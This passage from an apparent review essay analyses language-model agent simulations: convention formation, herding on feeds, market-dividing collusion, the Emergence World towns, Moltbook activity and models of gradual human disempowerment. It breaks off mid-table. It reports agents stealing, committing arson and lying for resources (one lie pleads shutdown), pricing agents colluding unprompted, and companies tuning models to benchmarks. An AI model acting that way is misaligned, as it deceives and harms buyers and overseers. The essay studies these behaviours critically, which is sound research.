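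where *p* is the influence of advertising and the media and *q* is the influence of earlier adopters. (With *p* at zero, this is the imitation model of the heat pumps.) Zeng and colleagues use 0.01 for *p* and 0.15 for *q*. At the start, 1% of people adopt per year. Once half have adopted, the rate is 4.25% a year, and at 80% it is back down to 2.6%. The total follows an S-shaped curve, and anyone can change *p* or *q* and see what happens.

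Zeng and colleagues then imagine rebuilding the model with 100 language-model consumers, among them Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, who distrusts it. The first difficulty is that a step in a diffusion model often represents a year, while a conversation lasts minutes. The modeller can either simulate thousands of conversations for each simulated year, most of them trivial, or use one conversation to represent them all, which has no established justification.

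If Novy and Stony have only one conversation a year, the modeller tells them to discuss the product and limits the number of turns. They may still not reach a decision. The modeller could add a rule that a consumer adopts the product after seeing six advertisements, but then the conversations would no longer matter. Stony may also be too easy to persuade. If Novy says "Remember?" about a demonstration that never took place, Stony may believe it and buy the product at once. But a Stony who never changed his mind would also be useless in a model of how people come to accept new things.

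The simulation gives the modeller a curve and a very long transcript. If the curve is too steep, the modeller can't reduce a parameter such as *q* and has to rewrite the prompts by trial and error. Zeng and colleagues call this an uncanny valley, after the unease people feel about robots that look almost human. The agents are too complicated to make a mechanism clear, and the modeller has interfered with them too much for them to pass as people.

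This thought experiment probably overstates how little a modeller can control. Yang and colleagues switched off a feed, Regmi and colleagues removed memory tools, and Wu and Xiao measured separately how often gossip reached an agent and how strongly the agent responded. These controls have a clear social meaning, even if the agents stay opaque. Results that depend on the agents themselves are harder to explain, such as the changes in the town's economy when Regmi and colleagues replaced one language model with another.

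Larooij and Törnberg reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Agent-based models have earned trust either by being closely calibrated to data or, like Schelling's, by being simple, and they doubt that simulations with language models meet either condition yet. They would use them mainly to generate ideas early in a project. Zeng and colleagues recommend such simulations for role play, training and the study of argument, where the conversation itself is what matters.

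A simulation that had repeatedly predicted the effects of real changes could be valuable to a government even if no one could explain its predictions. OASIS, AgentSociety and Light Society have no such record yet.

When the agents represent AI systems rather than people, a language model's weaknesses belong in the simulation. A company's purchasing agent is a language model with a prompt, so if it accepts a seller's false reminder of something that never happened, that weakness is a property of the product. Researchers then have to establish that the models, prompts and rules in the laboratory resemble those in use, and that the agents' collective behaviour resembles that of deployed agents. Platforms such as Moltbook provide some field data on collective behaviour.

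## Experiments on societies of AI agents

When agents represent only themselves, the experiment has to resemble the setting in which companies would use them, but researchers don't have to show that the agents behave like people. To learn how shops' pricing agents will treat each other, for example, a researcher needs the models the shops would use and tools with the same powers, such as changing a price without asking a manager. The incentives also matter, because an agent told only to raise profits may behave differently from one that must also keep its customers. The interaction protocol matters because agents that see a rival's price at once may compete differently from agents that see it a day later. Even the layout of a prompt can affect the results. A bulleted persona, for example, cut cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents by 76 percentage points.

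Researchers have mostly had to give up some control to get this resemblance. Their experiments range from games with a few rules, which they can repeat dozens of times, to a public network of agents that nobody can rerun.

### How a population settles on a letter

Barrie and Törnberg thought the outcome of the naming game might come from the published literature, and the game is very different from any real use of AI. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2025). They state that their agents are not proxies for people.

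The standard population has 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each encounter, the software picks two agents at random and shows each the same ten letters in a different random order. Each agent chooses a letter. Both gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. An agent's prompt lists its last five encounters, with both players' choices and the points the agent won or lost. The prompt includes an instruction to maximise the agent's own points but no mention of a wider population, so no agent is instructed to look for a letter everyone could share.

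Two agents choosing at random from ten letters match one time in ten, so most early encounters fail. Several letters are about equally common for a while. Then one gets slightly ahead, its users match more often and keep using it, and it soon takes over. With three of the four models, the whole population had settled on one letter by population round 15, where a population round is a unit of time scaled to the number of agents. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 agents and populations choosing from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

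Over many runs, some letters won much more often than others, so the agents were not treating all letters alike. When the full alphabet was available, this was because individual agents strongly preferred A from the start. But favourites also appeared when new agents showed no preference. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the game to two letters, Q and M, and measured how an agent running on Llama 3.1 chose at each stage.

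| What the agent remembers | Chance that it picks M |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% |
| One encounter (average over the four possible histories) | 48.7% |
| Two encounters (average over the eight likeliest histories) | 56.3% |

The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable from 50%. After one encounter, an agent almost always repeats a letter that matched and abandons one that didn't, whichever letter it is. The bias appears after two failures. An agent that played M against Q, and then Q against M, picks M next 84.8% of the time. If the letters are swapped in that history, an unbiased agent should pick Q 84.8% of the time, but this one picks Q only 45.1%. M therefore becomes a little more common, so more encounters succeed with M, and the population usually settles on it.

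These researchers tested a new agent 10,000 times, and a company that did the same would conclude that it had no preference between the letters. The bias is still a property of the individual model, since anyone can find it by giving a single agent the right memories. But it is hard to know which memories to try, and running a population shows which ones agents acquire.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

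The same team then tested how stable a convention is. They started with populations in complete agreement on one letter and introduced a committed minority of agents that always used the other. Above a certain size, this group converted everyone else. A similar experiment with people had put the threshold at about 25%. Among the language models it ranged from 2% to 67%, so in at least one case the committed agents had to outnumber the others.

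The threshold depended on the model and on which letter the population had adopted. More committed agents were needed to dislodge the letter that a model's populations tended to favour than the other one. Populations running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. The 2% figure came from Llama 3 in a population of 48, so it amounts to about one committed agent.

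These agents remembered three encounters, while those in the other populations remembered five. The shorter memory probably made the old convention easier to displace. For the other models, the minority had to succeed within 30 population rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. The figures are better evidence that the threshold varies widely than of its value for any particular model.

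The evidence that conventions form is much stronger. With ten letters, the researchers ran the game 40 times on each of the two newer Llama models, 27 times on Claude and 20 times on Llama 2. With two letters, they ran it 40 times on each model. These are enough runs to establish that populations of these models reliably agree in this game and that some letters win more often than they would by chance. They don't show that one stubborn agent could change how a company's purchasing agents write contracts, because those agents would have reasons to prefer one contract to another.

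### Generative safety in five stages

Pierucci and colleagues want to make such experiments part of a systematic method, their five-stage generative safety programme. They illustrate it with a simulated news feed modelled on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents.

| Stage | What researchers do | In the news feed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Choose a collective harm to study | Herding, in which agents converge on the same items because of what others do |
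| Microspecification | State which local rules might be enough to produce it | Agents respond to visible likes, or to an item's position |
| Generative experimentation | Build those rules into a simulation and vary them | Shuffle the items, and hide, show or plant likes |
| Intervention design | Change the agents or the protocol to suppress the harm | Change how the feed ranks items |
| Observational validation | Compare the results with agents in real use | Compare with data from a platform such as Moltbook |

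Researchers vary one part of the interaction protocol at a time, such as whether agents act in turn or at the same time. For example, if herding disappears when likes are hidden, likes were probably part of the cause, but if it persists, something else is causing it.

In the feed experiment, agents without memory repeatedly browsed 48 items and decided which to endorse. The software reshuffled the items for every visit, so popular ones were no more likely than others to be at the top. The agents endorsed almost nothing below the first few positions, however many likes an item had. Among the items in those first positions, visible likes made an endorsement more likely, but a large number of likes had no more effect than a small one.

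The underlying study was an unpublished manuscript by the same team. Their summary does not name the models or give the number of runs or the effect sizes. The study therefore illustrates the method well but is weak evidence about language models in general, because a preference for the top of a list could differ a lot between models.

This result also does not imply herding by itself. Suppose every agent endorses the top three items. If the order is reshuffled on each visit, each item is in the top three one time in 16, so endorsements spread fairly evenly over all 48 and the agents don't converge. They would converge if the platform showed everyone the same order. If it also ranked items by likes, the items that got likes early would stay at the top. Pierucci and colleagues warn that an attacker who controlled the ranking could direct the attention of a whole population. Showing each agent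 a different order might therefore be an easy defence, though it would also make the ranking less useful.

### Dividing a market

Agents can also cause harm together without any harmful instruction. Pierucci and colleagues cite *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin and colleagues, 2024), in which agents acted as firms and chose how much of several goods to supply. Nobody told them to collude, but they learned to divide the markets among themselves, which kept their profits above the competitive level.

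An example with invented numbers shows what this does to buyers. Two firms can both sell two goods. Each unit costs 10 to make, and the price of each good is 100 minus the total quantity on sale. If the firms compete in both markets, each supplies 30 units of each good, the point at which neither gains by changing its own supply. The price is 40, and each firm earns

2 × 30 × (40 − 10) = 1,800.

If each firm keeps to one good, it supplies 45 units, the price rises to 55, and it earns

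45 × (55 − 10) = 2,025.

Both firms are better off, while buyers pay 15 more per unit and get a quarter less of each good. Someone who inspected either agent alone would see a firm specialising in one product, which is normal business, so the harm is visible only to someone who looks at both markets.

This kind of experiment shows that agents can reach such a division by pursuing profit. How often deployed pricing agents would do so depends on the number of firms, how easily new ones can enter, and how much the agents can see of each other's sales. Pierucci and colleagues also cite a later market experiment on remedies, in which forbidding collusion in the agents' prompts could fail when collusion was profitable, but rules enforced by separate software while the agents were running could reduce it.

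### Five towns with the same rules

The company Emergence AI built a much richer setting, in which agents also had rules that only the prompt enforced. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns of ten agents each, which ran for up to 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. Each agent had three kinds of memory, more than 120 tools and a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator. Agents could visit over 40 places, read real news and vote on proposals at the town hall. A proposal with 70% approval could change the rules or remove a member. Agents had to earn energy and died when it ran out.

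The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, and the prompts repeated these prohibitions. But the software gave agents tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings. The table combines figures from the paper with crime counts from Emergence AI's blog post, *Emergence World*.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
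| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead after about 4 days) | 183 | Few proposals | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | None | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | The most votes of any town | 12 |

The GPT-5-mini town had almost as few crimes as the Claude town, but its agents died because they didn't do what was necessary to get energy. A test that measures only harmful behaviour can't distinguish a peaceful society from one whose agents do very little.

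The Claude town did less well on honesty. In a typical lie, an agent told others "0 CC, I will shut down, send me 1" when its account still held compute credits (CC), the town's currency. Akkil and colleagues had a language model flag possible deceptions, then checked them against the town's records. The check was necessary because the model had also flagged truthful reports of theft and arson as made up. The Claude total of 18 deceptions excludes 11 flagged statements that were part of experiments the agents had openly declared.

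The ranking on deception depends partly on how long the agents lived. The ten Claude agents lived for 15 days, or 150 agent-days, so their 18 deceptions come to 0.12 per agent-day. The Grok agents lived for at most about 40 agent-days in total, so their four deceptions come to at least 0.10 per agent-day. On this measure, the Claude and Grok towns were about equally deceptive, and the Gemini town, at 0.03, was the least deceptive of the three.

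### What one run per town permits

Emergence AI ran each configuration "several times" and reports figures from one representative run of each. Akkil and colleagues say that the broad outcome was the same in every run, though the numbers varied, and that they are not ranking the models. They used cheaper models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, rather than each company's best.

A town's ten agents are not ten independent observations, because one theft can start a feud that involves everybody. Each column of the table therefore has only one observation per town. The repeated runs make the broad outcomes more credible, but if "several" meant five, five collapses in five runs would be compatible with a true collapse rate of about 55%. The study is good evidence that the same rules can lead to very different societies under different models. It can't support the claim that a Gemini population commits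 about four times as many crimes as a Grok one, especially since the Grok agents had only four days to commit crimes.

For safety, the most interesting question about the mixed town is whether agents pick up bad behaviour from each other. The blog post reports that Claude agents that were peaceful among themselves "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in mixed company, and concludes that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. According to the paper, the two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all of them by one agent, Kade.

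Counting actions overstates the contrast with the Claude town, because Kade's three violations may belong to a single quarrel. One of the two Claude agents in the mixed town was an offender, compared with none of the ten in the Claude town. If one of the twelve was going to offend whatever its surroundings, it had a one in six chance of being in the mixed town. This is too little evidence to establish contagion or rule it out.

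There is more evidence that company can improve behaviour. Violations fell from 4.6% of actions in the Grok town to 0.4% among the mixed town's Grok agents. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and one of them committed nine of their ten violations, so a different outcome for that one agent could have changed the rate a lot. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, accounted for 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown of the mixed town. (The blog post's count for the same town is 352.)

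Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime in the mixed town levelled off either because the behaviour had run its course or because the population had developed some restraint. A simpler possibility, mentioned in the blog post, is that crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. Akkil and colleagues also hope that the first week of a run could give early warning of how it will end. Five towns are too few to test this, and the runs in two of them ended within the first week.

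Their practical advice doesn't depend on the comparison between models. An instruction not to burn down a building may fail after weeks of pressure from other agents, so they recommend that the software block the action unless certain conditions hold. This agrees with the market experiments, in which enforcement outside the agents worked better than a prohibition in the prompt.

### Changing one sentence

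A much smaller simulation gives a clearer idea of cause. In the Energy Society, built by Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, five agents answer exam questions to earn energy and spend it whenever they generate text. The cost of a call to the model is

*C* = 0.015 × *T* × √*S*,

where *T* is the number of tokens and *S* the size of the model in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens therefore cost a 4-billion-parameter model 30 units and a 9-billion-parameter model 45. A correct answer earns between 200 and 800 units, depending on difficulty. An agent with no energy left stops until another agent donates some.

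Hansen and colleagues ran every condition with the same five random seeds, so the agents faced the same questions each time. One comparison changed only the stated goal, from maximising the agent's own energy to maximising everyone's. With the shared goal, agents gave energy to revive others, sometimes running out themselves. In another variant, agents could easily sabotage each other but rarely did, although under the selfish goal they sometimes gave self-serving advice.

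The experiment had only five runs per condition, and all the models were small enough to run on a personal computer. But the goal was the only thing that changed, so it very probably caused the donations. In a human-proxy simulation, the donations would be weak evidence of generosity, because the prompt asked for concern for the group. The finding is useful to a company deciding what goal to give its agents, because a shared goal can lead some of them to give away resources they need to keep working.

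### Moltbook in numbers

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and communities, but its members are supposed to be AI agents. Most run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. At regular intervals, a scheduler called the heartbeat makes the agent fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server and follow it. The agent checks the feed and may comment or post.

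The size of this society depends on what one counts. Moltbook's homepage has listed more than 2.8 million agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). When the total was 1.5 million, the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled all the agents, an average of 88 each. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that about 185,000 agents had posted or commented by 6 October, when their data ends. These agents had written 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments, though roughly half the comments were on a small number of posts that spam programs had flooded. The number of agents active in a week peaked at nearly 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%.

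De Marzo and colleagues left out the flooded posts and found several statistical patterns known from human platforms. Most posts get little attention while a few attract enormous discussions, and a few communities receive most of the posts. Interest in a post also fades much as it does on Twitter, with the growth rate of its comments falling roughly in inverse proportion to its age.

Upvotes increase more slowly with the number of comments on Moltbook than on Reddit. A Reddit discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but a Moltbook discussion has only about six times as many, because upvotes there grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79. De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations, including downvotes and the author's reputation, and none explained the difference.

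The website's design may explain more of the similarities than its members do. Moltbook copied Reddit's feed and voting system, and a feed that promotes popular posts tends to concentrate attention whether its readers are people or agents. Several mechanisms can produce the same curve, as with the two models of heat pump ownership. De Marzo and colleagues think the patterns come from agents following majorities and popular content, which agents could do without resembling people in other respects.

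### Comments without conversation

The exchanges themselves look much less human. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. The first comment on a post typically arrived within 55 seconds, but 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. In 85.6% of threads with any comments, no comment received a reply. When one agent responded to another, the second responded to the first in only 3.3% of cases, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

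De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of discussions were flat in this way, but they counted only those with at least 25 comments. The typical thread in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had two commenters, so there was little opportunity for replies to replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues also missed some nested comments on their first pass through the site, so their figure of 85.6% may be too high. The two studies still agree on the general shape of discussions. In De Marzo and colleagues' data, a discussion with ten times as many comments was more than ten times as wide but only about a quarter deeper.

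Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, view the agents' social abilities more favourably. They followed 148,000 agents during the first month and found that agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. This is hard to reconcile with Zerhoudi and colleagues' finding that 92.5% of communities contained every topic in about equal proportions. The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things, since an agent can copy the style that earns votes in a community without staying on its topic or replying to anyone.

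Much of the behaviour seems to come from the checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to identify six changes during the 40 days they studied, and compared activity before and after. New limits on how often agents could post took effect immediately. Agents largely ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist. This may explain why votes were so scarce at first, but it doesn't explain the exponent of 0.79. If agents upvoted half as often in every discussion, a discussion ten times as large would still get ten times as many upvotes.

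These changes are the closest Moltbook comes to an experiment, though other things on the platform were changing in the same weeks. They support Pierucci and colleagues' view that designers can alter a population's behaviour through the protocol. They also limit what we can learn from Moltbook about AI agents in general, since a different checklist might have produced longer conversations.

### Who was posting

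Moltbook became famous because its agents seemed to discuss their own consciousness, found a religion called Crustafarianism and publish manifestos against humanity. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, argues that people were behind most of this. Li's method relies on the heartbeat. An agent that acts on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person who tells an agent to post can do so at any time. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation,

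CV = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) ÷ (average gap).

Li measured how irregularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 11 and 0.7 hours give about 1.5. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as influenced by people. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were in the first group, 54.8% were in the second and the rest were in between.

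Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six themes that had attracted wide attention. None was clearly autonomous, although Li could not classify two of them by their posting rhythm. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from accounts that posted irregularly. The first manifesto against humanity came from an account in the middle range, but Li attributes it to people too, because such posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total after a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's own instructions, and the evidence about supposed secret languages was mixed.

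The rhythm is a weaker clue than it first seems. Suppose an agent wakes on a perfectly regular schedule but posts only with probability *p* each time. The gaps between its posts then have

CV = √(1 − *p*).

If an entirely autonomous agent posts on one waking in five, the value is 0.89, which puts it in Li's middle group. It would have to post on more than three wakings in four to be classed as autonomous, so the 15.3% figure is probably too low. Programs can also post at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting had irregular timing, although many acted less than a minute apart and the busiest had a typical gap of 0.012 seconds. No person was typing those messages, though someone may well have written the script that sent them.

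Li's other checks are inconclusive. In the version released five days earlier, Li reported that promotional content and disposable owner accounts were more common among irregular posters. In the revised version, with more data and a different calculation, neither was significantly related to timing. This leaves the shutdown as the main test. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards were irregular, which suggests that people returned first. But Li also attributes a rise in regular accounts over the following three days to scheduled agents resuming before their owners did. A theme's decline after the shutdown isn't clear evidence that people were behind it either, since "my human" came from the platform yet declined more than Crustafarianism or talk of consciousness.

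The case for human involvement is stronger than the timing method alone would make it, because much of the evidence doesn't depend on timing. Li cites investigators who found that Moltbook's exposed database let anyone post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. People therefore probably started or staged many of the famous episodes, although the exact share of accounts under human influence is unknown.

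## Models of institutions, markets and the loss of human influence

A simulation of gradual disempowerment would need people who can lose influence, institutions that respond to them, and AI systems that could take over what people do. The naming game does not include jobs or votes, and Emergence World had no human inhabitants for its agents to displace. Kulveit and colleagues wrote an argument rather than a model, but it is specific enough to show what a modeller would have to include.

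They call an institution aligned to the extent that it produces what people want. In their view, institutions' dependence on people as workers and customers contributes more to this alignment than votes and boycotts do. Coffee, for example, is easy to buy because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because customers have wages to spend. No modern economy has existed without this dependence, so how much it contributes is hard to judge.

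| System | What people contribute | What a simulation could represent | What lacks data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, which earns about 60% of US gross domestic product, and consumer spending, which makes up about 70% | Firms replace staff with AI, and households that lose wages spend less | How many major business decisions AI systems make |
| Culture | Creating ideas, choosing among them and passing them on | People and AI systems share content, and some of it spreads | How far harmful ideas would spread if they no longer needed human followers |
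| State | Taxes, officials, soldiers and police | A government sets taxes and services according to its revenue and the risk of unrest | How much a government would concede to people it no longer needed |

(The two percentages overlap because wages pay for much of the spending.) The entry for culture rests on an idea from evolutionary theory. Ideologies that ruin the people who hold them have tended to disappear, because those people's communities lose out to others. This limit would weaken if AI systems could keep such ideologies going by themselves.

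The closest historical evidence on how states might behave when they depend less on their citizens comes from countries that rely on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that these governments are less accountable to their citizens because they need less tax from them. A modeller could use such countries for a first estimate of how much influence citizens would lose to AI, but the estimate would probably be too low, because oil states still need people to serve as police and AI might replace them.

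Losses in one system can also weaken the others. Suppose AI takes over most work and the government replaces the lost wages with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. Household spending recovers, so firms still have a reason to make what people want. But people now depend for their income on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. The remedy for the economy makes everything depend on the state staying responsive just when it has less reason to, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising against limits on AI.

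The same connections can also work in people's favour. For example, voters can tax AI profits and use the money to pay for human work. A simulation that included lobbying but left out elections would therefore show people losing influence because of how it was built. To avoid this, a modeller would need to know how strong each connection is in both directions, but most have not been measured.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In a simulation, progress could depend on the society itself. It might slow, for instance, if households became too poor to buy what AI companies sell.

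### Measuring influence

Human influence is difficult to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that this doesn't show how agency is distributed among people. A value of 0.5 could mean that everyone has lost half their influence or that half the population has lost all of it.

Income is a poor proxy for human influence. In the milder of the scenarios Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. Employment can also mislead. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the assistants shape what those teams produce, human values could lose influence while employment stays high. Kulveit and colleagues propose new statistics, such as AI's share of the economy as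 a category separate from labour and capital, but nobody has yet established what levels would indicate a serious threat to human influence.

### A decline that the modeller assumes

A small calculation shows how much depends on the missing numbers. It is an illustration and has no data behind it. Let *h* be the human share of influence, and suppose that in each unit of time, or step, it falls at a rate of

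δ × *h* × (1 − *h*).

The factor 1 − *h* represents the idea that people who have lost influence are less able to resist losing more, so the decline speeds up. The factor *h* slows it again when there is little left to lose. The time from *h* = 0.99 to one half is ln(99) ÷ δ, or about 46 steps if δ is 0.1 and 92 if δ is 0.05. (A program that updates *h* once per step needs one or two steps more.)

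The two societies are hard to tell apart early in the decline. After ten steps, *h* is 0.973 with the higher δ and 0.984 with the lower one. An observer who could measure influence only to within two percentage points would miss this difference, even though the society with the higher δ will reach the halfway point in half the time.

The calculation assumes the decline rather than explaining it. If people also regain a fixed fraction ρ of their lost influence in each step, this adds ρ × (1 − *h*) to the change. With δ at 0.1, the decline then stops when *h* reaches one half if ρ is 0.05, and never starts if ρ is 0.1.

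Language-model agents would add something only if δ and ρ came from behaviour that researchers had tested. For example, agents playing managers might decide each month whether to replace a team with AI, and their decisions would supply one component of δ. But those decisions would first have to match the decisions of real managers in similar firms. That test would be hard to pass, because interview agents predicted choices about money poorly and the language models differed widely in the study of the race to build AI.

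*The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses different equations, which model human skill instead of influence, and finds a different kind of decline. It assumes that learning requires both existing ability and practice, and that people forget what they don't use. Under these assumptions, skill holds up until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, then collapses, leaving people dependent on AI in a way that is hard to reverse. This suggests a different policy of requiring people to do some tasks without AI. In the model, doing 20% of tasks this way preserves most of their ability. The paper also cites evidence that, after 12 weeks of working with AI, doctors who perform colonoscopies found 21% fewer precancerous growths when the AI was taken away. Measurements like this could help set such a model's parameters.

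### The nearest simulations

There appears to be no published simulation with language-model agents that tests gradual disempowerment directly. Existing work covers some of the parts.

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) uses agents that follow simple rules to simulate people who hand their thinking over to AI. Its main purpose is to test whether a set of measures can detect when people become more productive with AI but less able to manage without it. The paper describes the simulation as a stylised testbed, so the results aren't evidence about how quickly real people lose skills.

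Two other simulations include both an economy and a government. In *SimCity* (2025), language models play households, firms, a central bank and a government. The simulation reproduces a set of known economic patterns, but its builders have not calibrated it quantitatively to real data and say it does not predict reality. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a planner sets tax rates for a population of agents with personas. When the agents could vote, some majorities exploited the minority, and changes of leader sometimes improved welfare.

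To study disempowerment, a researcher could add AI workers to an economy like these and let tax revenue shift from wages to AI profits. The town built by Regmi and colleagues shows that such an economy would also need wages and prices that adjust. The results would depend heavily on the government's prompt, because a planner told to maximise citizens' welfare would go on doing so however little it needed their taxes. The researcher would have to give the planner an interest of its own, such as staying in office, and then see whether it treated citizens worse as it needed them less.

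*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests another variable, permeability, which is the extent to which events in an economy of AI agents affect the human economy, and vice versa. A crash among trading agents would do little harm to people if the two economies were nearly separate, but could spread quickly if they were closely connected. The paper proposes ways to design the boundary between them but does not simulate these designs.

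### A market that runs on test scores

The most thoroughly checked simulation of institutions concerns AI companies. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, influence which models people choose and which companies investors fund, so companies have an incentive to improve on whatever the tests reward. Evaluators can make it harder to tailor models to a test by keeping its questions private. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to test whether private benchmarks bring scores closer to what users actually get.

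Each language-model agent in the simulation represents an organisation. The agents play the strategy teams of six AI companies, a regulator and four types of funder, and they make decisions once a month for 40 months. Fixed rules control the media and 51 groups of consumers, who differ in what they need from a model, how much they trust published scores and how easily they can switch.

A company's model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A benchmark gives each ability a weight, and the score is the weighted sum plus random error. Published scores never fall, because companies are assumed to report their best result so far. Consumers' satisfaction depends on the same six abilities, weighted by what those consumers need. The quantity of interest is the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs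 the benchmark matches best.

The simulation controls what each agent knows. Every agent can see the scores and market shares, and each company also knows its own plans and beliefs. The true abilities, the benchmark weights and consumers' real satisfaction never appear in any agent's prompt, so companies have to infer what a benchmark rewards by comparing their scores with the scores they expected. A clear advantage of simulation is that researchers can see a model's true abilities, which no outsider can observe in the real market.

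Dave and colleagues compared a market in which all 13 benchmarks were public with one in which all were private. When a benchmark became private, the program also changed that benchmark's weights, so the hidden questions rewarded a somewhat different mix of abilities. They ran each version 10 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 playing the organisations and 50 times with simple rules playing them instead.

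With the language model, private benchmarks narrowed the gap on ten of the 13. They widened it in all ten runs on the other three, which test instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

The clinical benchmark shows why. Its largest weight, 0.65, is on knowledge. Suppose, with otherwise invented numbers, that the remaining 0.35 is on reasoning and that a company's model has a knowledge of 0.6 and a reasoning ability of 0.8. The public score is

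0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.67.

If the private questions weight the two abilities equally, the score rises to 0.70. The model has not changed and doctors are no more satisfied with it, so the score now overstates their satisfaction even more than before. Companies in the simulation tend to be stronger at reasoning than at knowledge because the benchmarks as a whole give reasoning more weight. When a private version moves weight away from a company's strengths, the score falls instead.

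| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the language model with simple rules | Same direction on 12 of 13 benchmarks |
| Make benchmarks private without changing their weights | No stable pattern; each gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs |
| Apply both sets of weights to companies' final abilities | Correct direction on all 13 |
| Apply both sets of weights to companies' starting abilities | Wrong direction on three |
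| Include a benchmark of expert knowledge from the start, using simple rules | Clinical and legal gaps never widened; instruction following always did |
| Count only consumers who care most about safety | Four of the 13 results changed direction |

Dave and colleagues also repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, though only three times each.

These checks make the cause within the simulation unusually clear. Multiplying a company's abilities by the change in weights accounts for almost the whole effect, including 93% to 96% of it in the runs with simple rules. The simulation still has to be run, because calculating from the starting abilities gives the wrong answer on three benchmarks. The final pattern appears only after companies have spent months investing in what the benchmarks reward. The language models contribute little to this result, since simple rules produce nearly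 the same one.

The choice between rules and language models mattered more in a small comparison by Dave and colleagues of evaluators with conflicts of interest. The effect on market concentration was positive with one kind of decision-maker and negative with the other. Deciding which result to believe would require evidence about how real companies respond.

Dave and colleagues call their simulation a generator of hypotheses for similar reasons. They chose the benchmarks' weights and the formula for satisfaction themselves, so the gap is partly a product of their definitions. They did not test whether any real benchmark's private questions reward a different mix of abilities from its public ones. Private questions also stop companies from training on the answers, but the simulation uses a single change of weights to represent both this benefit and other differences. The result can't be compared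 with a real case either, because nobody has taken a set of benchmarks and changed only whether they were private.

Researchers could look for this effect in a benchmark that has both public and private questions. They could estimate which abilities each set rewards and check whether the private scores favour models with those abilities. If they do, customers who rely on such scores would have less influence over companies than they think, and consumer choice would have less influence than it appears to from sales figures.

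### Insuring firms against AI's mistakes

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulates firms deciding whether to adopt AI, a decision that would contribute directly to δ. The market has 300 firms, four AI vendors, four private insurers and a backstop insurer for firms that can't get cover elsewhere. The language model Qwen3-8B generates the firms' decisions to adopt AI and buy insurance, as well as the negotiations. Formulas set the premiums and settle the claims. Each run covers 300 days in 100 rounds.

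The losses come from actual mistakes by an AI agent. Yuan and colleagues had the agent attempt 68,058 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and updating records, in an isolated workspace. A checking program recorded its failures, and a set of formulas converted them into financial losses. Yuan and colleagues then ran the market three times with insurance and three times without, using the same failures each time.

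| After 300 days, average of three runs | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
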